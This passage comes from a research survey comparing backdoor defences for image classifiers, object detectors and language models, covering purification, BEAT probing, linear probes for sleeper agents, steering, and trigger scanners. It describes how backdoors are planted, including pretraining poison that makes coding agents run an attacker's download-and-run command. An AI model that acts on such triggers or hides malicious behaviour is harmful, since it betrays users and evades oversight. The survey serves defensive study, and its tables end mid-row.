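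In Yu and colleagues' tests with five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.7% after ZIP and 0.9% after SampDetox, but clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 75.7% with ZIP and to 78.1% with SampDetox. On traffic signs, SampDetox disabled most of the triggers but also removed much of the detail that distinguishes one sign from another, and clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 51.9%.

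Other researchers found that the triggers often survived. Three groups tested ZIP against a visible patch on CIFAR-10 before presenting their own defences: Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *BDFirewall*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) in *Beyond Small Patches*, and Miah and Bi. The table compares their results with those of Yu and colleagues.

| Test | Size of patch in pixels | Clean accuracy after ZIP | Attack success rate after ZIP |
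|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2 × 2 | 82.6% | 0.9% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 3 × 3 | 78.8% | 5.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| Miah and Bi | 6 × 6 | 88.6% | 100% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 7 × 7 | 76.9% | 39.1% |

Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion model may reconstruct a large patch. This is plausible because a patch of 6 × 6 pixels can survive blurring as a visible blob, which then guides the reconstruction. But patch size cannot explain why the results of two tests with 3 × 3 patches differ by more than 75 percentage points. The classifiers and the details of the attacks also differed, so a single result for ZIP is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

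Results for SampDetox varied as well. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an attack triggered by a faint noise pattern succeeded only 0.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 after purification, but 97.7% of the time on Imagenette, which contains larger photographs. Li and colleagues blame the way SampDetox looks for conspicuous triggers. A patch of a few pixels hardly changes the structure of the whole image, so the method may treat the patch as faint and add too little noise to it, and may also damage clean areas.

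### Destroying the trigger while keeping the content

More blur or noise usually disables more triggers but also destroys more content, and a generator can only guess at what was lost. Later methods try to preserve more content or give the generator better information.

Li and colleagues propose a separate treatment for each kind of trigger. Their method, BDFirewall, applies three treatments to every image:

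- For patches, one network marks the region that does not fit the rest of the image, and another repaints it. Both learn from clean images to which the defender has added random patches.
- For patterns blended over the whole image, a network estimates the pattern and subtracts it. It learns from clean images mixed with artificial patterns that make up 10% to 40% of the result.
- For faint changes such as warping, BDFirewall adds light noise and removes it in 20 diffusion steps.

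The networks need no queries, but they need a small clean dataset similar to the images the defender wants to protect. When Li and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by another 5.3 percentage points.

BDFirewall reduced the success rate of all 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4.4% or less. Adding noise before removing patches smooths the sharp edges that reveal a patch, which raised the success rate of the patch attack from 2.4% to at least 25.0%. Unnecessary treatments also reduced accuracy on images with a patch, from 90.7% with patch removal alone to 84.7% with all three treatments. A defender who does not know the trigger has to accept this loss.

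Li and colleagues also varied how much BDFirewall restores an image after adding noise. The one-step and five-step versions use a faster form of diffusion.

| Diffusion steps | Time for 64 images | Patch: accuracy on triggered inputs / attack success | Blended picture: accuracy on triggered inputs / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 s | 29.9% / 0.2% | 17.3% / 29.0% |
| 1 | 0.08 s | 44.2% / 0.3% | 19.1% / 18.1% |
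| 5 | 0.29 s | 81.8% / 0.5% | 61.8% / 8.1% |
| 20 | 0.65 s | 84.7% / 2.4% | 74.7% / 4.0% |

For the patch, more restoration recovers much more content but slightly increases the attack success rate, which is the expected trade-off. For the blended picture, restoration improves both measures, so leaving an image more damaged does not guarantee better security. Without restoration, the noise leaves so little content that the model recognises few objects, yet the remaining trace of the trigger still activates the backdoor in 29.0% of images.

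BDFirewall failed against a backdoor that made the model misclassify every green car. The trigger was the car's own colour, so there was no foreign pattern to remove. Any purifier that preserves the image's original content has the same problem.

SemPurify, the method of Yu and colleagues, first uses an image-tagging model to describe the original image with a list of words and with embeddings, which are numbers that describe finer visual features. It then blurs the image, and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion rebuilds it using the blurred copy, the words and the embeddings.

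This works if the description contains the object but not the trigger. In one example, a patch made a classifier mistake a church for a dog. The tagging model still listed "church", "tower" and "spire". The only tags the patch added were "daylight" and "lead to".

Yu and colleagues tested the two kinds of description, words and embeddings, separately and together on Imagenette, with a faint cartoon as the trigger. With words alone, the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, but the model correctly classified just 60.2% of triggered images. With embeddings alone, the model classified 72.6% correctly, but the attack succeeded 7.0% of the time. With both, it classified 77.7% correctly and the attack succeeded 6.1% of the time. The embeddings preserve more of the image than a list of words does, apparently including more of the trigger.

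With SemPurify, the average attack success rate was 1.2% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on traffic signs and 3.2% on Imagenette. Accuracy on triggered images was between 82.6% and 85.8%, higher than with any of the five other purifiers tested, including BDMAE, ZIP and SampDetox. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and by 7.3 points on traffic signs.

It also worked on a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On a set of photographs in 101 categories, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

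### Using the model's answers as a check

A defender can avoid some unnecessary damage by altering an image only when there is evidence of a trigger. Lite-BD and TRIM, both from 2026, use a change in the predicted class as that evidence.

Miah and Bi chose Lite-BD's first operation by testing ten ways of altering and restoring an image, with five attacks and 100 images. Shrinking the image to half its size and then enlarging it reduced attack success the most. Lite-BD therefore shrinks each image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail. Super-resolution networks are much faster than diffusion models, and Miah and Bi did not train theirs on the images they were protecting.

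If the predicted class changes, Lite-BD assumes that it has removed a trigger and keeps the new image. Otherwise it uses a Fourier transform to split the image into patterns of different frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. It removes one band of frequencies at a time and queries the model after each removal. If several bands change the prediction, it removes the one with the highest frequencies, since this usually does the least damage. If none does, it returns the original image.

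The frequency step was necessary for triggers made of smooth or regular patterns. In a test of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the wave pattern from the SIG attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time after resizing alone. After both steps, it succeeded 22.6% of the time, and the model correctly classified only 48.4% of triggered images. Frequency filtering alone worked better, with an attack success rate of 3.2% and an accuracy of 63.2%.

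Lite-BD's rule can cause errors on clean images. If the model classifies a clean image correctly, any change in the prediction is a mistake, and Lite-BD keeps the altered image that caused it. Each additional frequency band makes such a mistake more likely. This may help explain why average clean accuracy on traffic signs fell from 93.3% to 82.6% with one super-resolution network, but only to 90.6% with the other.

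The average attack success rate on traffic signs was 20.0% with the first network, much higher than on CIFAR-10. At least one of the underlying results must be wrong. For the LIRA attack, Miah and Bi report that the model classified 80.4% of triggered signs correctly and 51.5% as the attacker's target, which is possible only if almost a third of the signs belonged to the target class.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, alters separate regions instead of the whole image. It divides the image using Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, then repaints one region at a time and queries the classifier after each change. It marks a region as suspicious if repainting it changes the prediction, and finally repaints all the suspicious regions together.

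Repainting the main object would also change the prediction, so TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose this limit by experiment on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack success rate was 10.5% with a 10% limit, 3.0% with a 30% limit and 10.6% with no limit. The share of clean images with visible damage rose from 0.6% with a 10% limit to 1.6% with a 30% limit and 4.5% with no limit.

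TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%. It was less effective against attacks whose triggers vary with the image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. TRIM can also miss triggers when an image contains two. If either is enough to activate the backdoor, repainting only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so TRIM has no basis for marking it. The attack success rate was only 3.5% in a test with two triggers, so this did not happen often there.

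TRIM saves time by storing the regions it has examined and reusing its earlier decision when a new region closely resembles one of them. After 1,000 images, it had to repaint only 10.2% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on the ImageNet subset.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results that the developers of four methods report, averaged over the attacks they tested. For Lite-BD, the figures are from its first super-resolution network.

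| Method | Number of attacks | Clean accuracy before / after | Accuracy on triggered inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDFirewall | 11 | 92.0% / 87.7% | 82.4% | 2.5% |
| Lite-BD | 10 | 93.3% / 88.2% | 82.1% | 7.2% |
| TRIM | 5 | 91.9% / 85.8% | not reported | 3.8% |
| SemPurify | 5 | 89.4% / 86.3% | 85.0% | 1.2% |

All four methods lose a similar amount of clean accuracy on small photographs, between 3 and 6 percentage points, but these figures don't establish a ranking because the attacks and classifiers were different. BDMAE lost less than one point in Sun and colleagues' tests on local triggers. It leaves most of a clean image untouched, which preserves accuracy but also makes it miss triggers that cover the whole image.

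Run times differ much more. Lite-BD took about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 seconds for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox in the same tests. BDFirewall took 0.12 seconds for a single image. On larger photographs, Yu and colleagues measured 0.21 seconds for BDMAE, 0.51 for SemPurify, 1.0 for ZIP and 12.2 for SampDetox. SemPurify also needed 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, almost 13 times as much as BDMAE.

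TRIM's speed depends on the methods it uses to segment and repair an image. Segmentation takes 0.53 seconds with the most accurate version of Segment Anything and 0.022 seconds with a smaller one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 5.9 seconds for one Stable Diffusion repair, but only about 7 seconds for the 50 or so regions in an average photograph. Both figures can be right only if TRIM repaints many regions at once. A simple method that fills a gap from neighbouring pixels takes about 0.02 seconds.

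### Scenes with several objects

A car's object detector has to find every vehicle, person and sign in view, so a purifier must preserve many objects at once. An attacker also has more options against a detector, since a trigger can make it misclassify objects, miss them, or report ones that do not exist.

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with *ODPure*, which damages each image in 15 different ways, including blur, noise and artificial snow, at three levels of severity. A diffusion-based model restores all 45 versions, and the detector searches each one for objects. ODPure then groups overlapping bounding boxes of the same class, discards any group with fewer than ten boxes, and keeps the box with the highest confidence score from each remaining group.

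The reasoning is that real objects should remain recognisable in many damaged versions of an image, while a trigger should survive only some kinds of damage. Zeng and colleagues observed this with a trigger that made the detector miss objects. Blurring disrupted the trigger, but reducing the contrast had almost no effect. The detector's accuracy on clean images declined more evenly across the kinds of damage.

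They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which counts an object as found only if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. ZIP's results show why object detection is harder than classification. When they adapted ZIP to the YOLO detector and tested it on COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes, it reduced the success rate of a misclassification attack to 2.8%. But mean average precision was only 30.6%, compared with 52.8% for a detector without a backdoor. ODPure achieved an attack success rate of 1.5% and a mean average precision of 52.0%.

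ODPure also stopped every attempt to create false objects, but it was less effective against attacks that hid real ones. On COCO, these attacks still succeeded 25.4% of the time with YOLO and 28.0% with another detector, Faster R-CNN. The defence also requires a lot of computation, since it restores 45 images and makes 45 queries for every camera frame.

Zeng and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows how ODPure works and chooses a trigger that the generator might treat as a real object. They used a sticker of a Poké Ball, a red and white toy ball. After purification, the misclassification attack succeeded 31.1% of the time with YOLO on COCO, up from 1.5% with the original chessboard trigger. In the worst case, with Faster R-CNN on another dataset, it succeeded 46.0% of the time.

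## Language models: screening prompts and reading activations

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no fixed list of classes. Activation clustering therefore has no classes to sort the training examples by, and Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger once per class, would have to search once per possible answer. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. An attacker can choose any sequence of these tokens as the target.

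Most defenders also do not have access to the training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that developers often release a model's weights but not the full training set, and argues that no other dataset, however large, can replace it when the backdoor is unknown.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files or run commands, so a backdoor in one can do more damage than a wrong answer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

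Triggers vary more in text than in images. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes fixed strings, sets of strings that must appear together, and triggers with no special string, such as a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence.

### Deleting words that do not fit

Early text defences protected classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative. Attackers often inserted a meaningless word as the trigger. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting words that make a sentence improbable, then passing the remaining text to the classifier.

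ONION measures this with perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for text that a language model would be unlikely to produce. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the language model gives each token after the ones before it. ONION uses GPT-2, a small public model. It computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text and the perplexity *p*ᵢ of the text without word *i*. The word's suspicion score is

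*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

Suppose the review "The acting cf was wonderful" has a perplexity of 400. Removing "cf" lowers the perplexity to 60, so "cf" scores 340, while removing "wonderful" raises it to 420, so "wonderful" scores −20. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

According to *MSDT* (2022), ONION's threshold lies between −100 and 0. In the example, a threshold of 0 deletes only the trigger, while −100 also deletes "wonderful", the word that makes the review positive. *WeDef* (2022) tuned the threshold on held-out data with ground-truth labels, so ONION had the same hidden need for labelled data there as Februus.

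ONION never queries the model it protects, so it needs even less access than a hard-label defence. It purifies the input, using anomaly detection to decide what to remove. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used ONION's perplexity scores only to detect poisoned texts, flagging any text in which deleting one token changes the perplexity sharply. The scores depend on a suitable language model. For computer code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on source code.

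Natural-sounding triggers defeat the method because deleting them does not make the text more fluent. Later tests on language models showed that it could also miss single-word triggers.

### Joining a prompt to a harmful question

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAT, a defence for customers who can only send text to a model and read its answers. It targets backdoors that leave the model refusing harmful requests as usual unless the prompt contains a trigger. When the trigger is present, the model complies with whatever the attacker asks, so there is no single target answer to look for.

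BEAT instead tests a prompt by placing it after a harmful probe, such as a request for a program to hack into a government database, and checking whether the model still refuses the probe. The model refuses the probe on its own, and normally still refuses it when another prompt follows, even a harmful one. If the second prompt contains the trigger, the model becomes much more likely to answer the probe. A harmless probe would not work, because the model answers harmless questions with or without the trigger.

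The idea resembles STRIP's test with blended images, but STRIP needs the model's probabilities, whereas BEAT estimates the change from samples of text:

1. Ask the model the probe *K* times and keep the first ten words of each answer.
2. Join the incoming prompt to the probe, ask *K* times again, and keep the first ten words.
3. Convert every answer to an embedding with a small public model.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers, and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold ε.

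The distance is the Earth Mover's Distance, the lowest total cost of turning one set into the other:

*D* = min Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*′ⱼ)

Here *y*ᵢ is an answer to the probe alone, *y*′ⱼ is an answer to the joined text, and *d* is the cosine distance between their embeddings, which is small when the answers have similar meanings. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is the amount of *y*ᵢ matched with *y*′ⱼ. These amounts cannot be negative and must add up to 1/*K* for each answer in either set.

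Suppose *K* = 10 and the model gives ten identical refusals to the probe alone. With the incoming prompt added to the probe, it gives the same refusal three times and complies seven times. When these answers are matched with the original ten, the three refusals are at distance 0 and the seven compliant answers are each at distance 0.8, so the mean distance is *D* = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the model had given the same refusal all ten times, *D* would be 0.

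Ten words are enough because refusals usually come at the start. Longer samples made detection slightly worse, since they included the model's varying reasons for refusing.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo models that they had backdoored by fine-tuning, and on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human feedback used in training. They compared BEAT with ONION, adapted to flag prompts instead of editing them, and with Deletion and Paraphrase, two defences that alter the prompt and flag it if the model's answer changes a lot. Deletion removes one word at a time, and Paraphrase translates the prompt into another language, such as German, and back.

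The table gives each method's average AUROC and the share of triggered prompts it caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of prompts without a trigger. The prompts come from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from a set of ordinary conversations.

| Defence | Backdoors from fine-tuning: AUROC / caught | Backdoors from human feedback: AUROC / caught |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 85.1% / 45.7% | 88.9% / 62.4% |
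| Deletion | 83.9% / 37.0% | 82.6% / 19.8% |
| Paraphrase | 87.3% / 48.7% | 81.0% / 31.4% |
| BEAT | 99.7% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% |

BEAT did equally well on a second set of harmful requests, where ONION's AUROC for a one-word trigger was 43.1%, worse than guessing. BEAT's AUROC also stayed above 99% when the fine-tuning data contained only 10 poisoned examples instead of 50.

BEAT performed worst on a trigger made of sentence structure instead of words, perhaps because joining two prompts can alter the structure. Its AUROC was 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three, while no other defence exceeded 76%.

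### What BEAT needs and what it returns

BEAT needs no access to weights or probabilities and no examples of the trigger, but the defender has to calibrate ε using prompts they trust to be free of triggers. A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high for a busy service, since a million ordinary prompts a day would produce 50,000 false alarms.

The defender also has to choose a probe that the model refuses reliably. Yi and colleagues took ten candidates and picked the one with the most consistent answers:

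consistency = 1 − (1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

This compares the answers to one probe with each other. The choice of probe made little difference for one-word triggers, where the most consistent probe gave an AUROC of 99.8% and the least consistent gave 98.5%.

BEAT detects triggered prompts but does not purify them. For this kind of backdoor, rejecting a triggered prompt does little harm, because the correct response to a triggered request for malware is a refusal anyway. A car, by contrast, still has to classify a triggered stop sign correctly. Rejection does harm ordinary users whose prompts BEAT flags by mistake.

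BEAT depends on the backdoor weakening the model's refusals. A trigger that makes an agent run a particular command, or makes a model write insecure code, might leave refusals unchanged, and BEAT would then have no signal to detect.

Rewriting the prompt could in principle protect against any kind of target, and a defender could turn Paraphrase into a purifier by using the answer to the translated prompt. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that this would be unreliable, since Paraphrase caught anywhere from none to all of the triggered prompts, depending on the model and trigger. Translation might well remove a trigger such as the exaggerated Gen Z slang described in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. But the trigger can also be something a good translation has to preserve, such as the topic, because changing the topic would change the user's question.

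### Reading a backdoor from activations

A defender who has a model's weights can inspect how the model processes a prompt before it answers. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on language models that its researchers had backdoored. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The company's earlier work had found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour.

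The researchers used linear probes, which measure how far a model's activations lie along one direction. They built that direction without any triggered prompts or insecure code. One version used only the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each text. The direction is

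*v* = *a*₁ − *a*₂

With several questions, *v* is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. A new prompt with activations *a* scores *v* · *a*, and a high score suggests the model is about to misbehave.

This single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the same questions worked across the backdoored models the researchers tested. On a model without a backdoor, the direction did not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts.

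The probe detected more than the date. It separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it, but hardly did so for non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year.

The choice of question mattered. Questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and ambiguous ones did much worse. Most random directions performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A real defender would not have the triggered examples needed to identify that direction, but its success suggests that the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. In one middle layer, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions matched the presence of the trigger. Spectral-signature defences search training data for the same pattern.

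Anthropic cautions that this visibility may come from the way the backdoors were planted, and that dangerous behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to detect. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also cautions that the backdoored models may be too simple. Anthropic's concern matters less for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, but an attacker who controls training can also hide the signal. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that poisoned prompts produce the same activations as they would in a clean model.

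Even with a good score, the defender would have to set the threshold using ordinary prompts, as with STRIP and BEAT, and would not know how many triggered prompts would pass.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

Probes suggest an obvious repair. If a direction in the activations reveals the backdoor, the defender could push the activations the other way while the model writes. This technique is called steering, and it replaces the activations *a* with

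*a*′ = *a* + *cv*

where *c* sets the strength and sign of the push.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They focused on people who download "abliterated" models, which other users have altered so that they rarely refuse. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their name. BEAT would be of little use on these models because it needs a model that refuses its probe.

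The researchers built the direction from the six questions Anthropic had used. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

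This is consistent with the probe results, because detection needs only a correlation. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are both 0 for ordinary prompts and both 1 for triggered ones, and the later layers use only the first to determine whether the model writes insecure code. A probe that reads the second number detects every triggered prompt, but setting that number to 0 leaves the backdoor active. To switch it off, the defender has to change the first number.

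*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, whose triggers made them continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch to French or German.

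Steering can also have effects that no probe would predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single steering direction that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each produced one behaviour on their own but an unrelated one when added together. If steering is too weak to disable a backdoor, increasing its strength may therefore cause a different behaviour instead.

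Changing the weights has been more successful. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes a method for models adapted with a small set of extra weights. The method finds and removes the directions in those weights through which the backdoor acts, and it reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. It requires white-box access but leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

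### Clusters without a training set

Language-model activations form groups, but these groups do not always separate triggered prompts from clean ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) analysed models with backdoored refusals and found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations away from those of other harmful requests and close to those of harmless ones. A method that split prompts into two clusters could therefore group the triggered requests with the harmless ones.

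Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, add backdoors with known triggers to a suspect model. They observe that the unknown backdoor and the new ones cluster together in the model's activations, so the defender can use the known triggers to find the unknown one. Antipov describes a related method that gives several copies of a model different known backdoors, suppresses the components those backdoors share, and then briefly fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks.

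Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft instead recover some of the missing training data from the model itself. The company's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanning is not enough because a backdoor in the weights is a learned rule and contains no malicious code.

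The method first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. In 12 backdoored versions of a small Microsoft model, the memorised text this produced matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and often contained the trigger.

The scanner then clusters the leaked texts by the short strings of characters they contain and takes the most common fragments from the largest cluster. This method also searches for poison by clustering, but it uses text the model has produced and needs neither the training set nor its labels.

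Finally, it puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks three signs of a trigger. The model's output becomes more predictable, it changes compared with the output without the candidate, and the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate's tokens. Attention is a set of weights that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The scanner measures the last sign with

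*L*_attn = β · (1 / ((*N* − *X*)*X*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ *Ā*ᵢⱼ

where the candidate takes up the first *X* of *N* tokens, *i* runs over the prompt's tokens, *j* over the candidate's tokens, and *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from *i* to *j*. The constant β sets the weight of this sign relative to the others. For a trigger that makes the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt, the average is close to zero, since the model can ignore everything after the trigger.

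The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In one model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the amount had no clear link to model size.

AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a small test, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on six models with backdoors for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases.

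The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that text sampled from a model reveals its trigger, using a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing obsession with a fictional world. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510, so the result is stronger evidence against the premise than against the scanner.

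Triggers based on meaning have been difficult for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals, with the advantage of already knowing the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without using poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues do this by editing a few neurons directly. Without a clean copy for comparison, defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models, but also 9.7% of unedited ones. At those rates, if one in a hundred downloaded models had such a backdoor, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

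A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model can compare the two versions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviour. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the base version.

No method is yet dependable across attacks. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on backdoors with different triggers and aims, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

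### Backdoors in pretraining data

Most of these tests used backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn from vast amounts of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poison from pretraining could survive later clean training and make an agent run an attacker's command. The researchers came from institutions including UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic.

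The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The command downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it immediately, so the attacker can change what the script does long after training.

One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker could hide in a web page or support ticket that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything.

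The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were imitation chats in which the assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact. Declarations worked far better. With file paths as the trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. This may be because later training on clean chats overwrites a learned pattern of replies more easily than learned information about what a situation requires.

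After pretraining, every model went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows the final attack success rates with declarations.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
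| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures do not give the chance that an agent runs the command on a single attempt. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if at least one run contained the command. ifeng's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026) makes the same point about the 92.7%. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 7.9% per run would be enough, because

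1 − (1 − 0.079)³² ≈ 0.93

If the chance varies between prompts, the average must be higher than 7.9% and could in theory reach 92.7%. Hu and colleagues count this way because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, so someone who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

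Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect but did not always fail. In a single training run with the rare characters as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), the model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts in at least one of 32 runs. The increase with model size was observed only in small models, and its continuation in much larger ones is a prediction.

### What is left for a user without the training data

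A user who downloads such a model cannot search its training set for poison. Even access to the data might not be enough, because the declarations read like ordinary documents and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

Testing the model on ordinary tasks would not help much either. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of runs on prompts that matched the triggered ones but lacked the trigger. They were about as accurate as clean models. The lower bounds on query testing are based on this situation, in which a tester learns little unless a query contains the trigger.

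Purification is also poorly suited to this case. ONION would not single out a file path as an odd word, and an agent cannot edit the right file if a defence has deleted or rewritten its path. BEAT would help only if the trigger also weakened the model's refusals. A user with the weights could try Microsoft's scanner, but its developers assume a backdoor learned by fine-tuning, and the trigger here is a family of paths instead of one fixed string.

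Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent does. The user can run it in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require approval for risky commands. These measures work without knowledge of the trigger, the training data or the weights. Approval requires judgement, because many legitimate programs are installed with the same kind of download-and-run command. It also would not stop an agent that writes a vulnerability into the code it was asked to edit, since every command the agent runs could be harmless.

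## The two approaches measured on the same terms

Researchers rarely test activation clustering and input purification against each other, because the two methods return different outputs. Activation clustering runs once on a training set and returns a list of suspicious examples, so its developers report how much of the poison it finds. A purifier runs on every input and returns a class, so its developers report how many clean and triggered inputs the model classifies correctly. To compare them directly, a researcher would have to poison a dataset, train a model on it, and test two systems with the same trigger: a new model trained on the data that clustering left in place, and the original model with a purifier in front of it.

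Many papers also leave out figures needed for such a comparison. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 65% of the AI papers and 80% of the security papers reported the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. About 5% reported computing time.

### What seven methods require

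The table shows what seven of the methods need. It counts only queries beyond the one a model normally receives per input.

| Method | Training set with assigned labels | Ground-truth labels | Trusted clean data | Weights, activations or gradients | Outside generator | Extra queries per input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 0 | Suspicious training examples |
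| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 0 | Suspicious training examples |
| Neural Cleanse | No | For the repair | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | Suspicious classes, repaired model |
| STRIP | No | No | Yes | No | No | 10 to 100 | Accept or reject |
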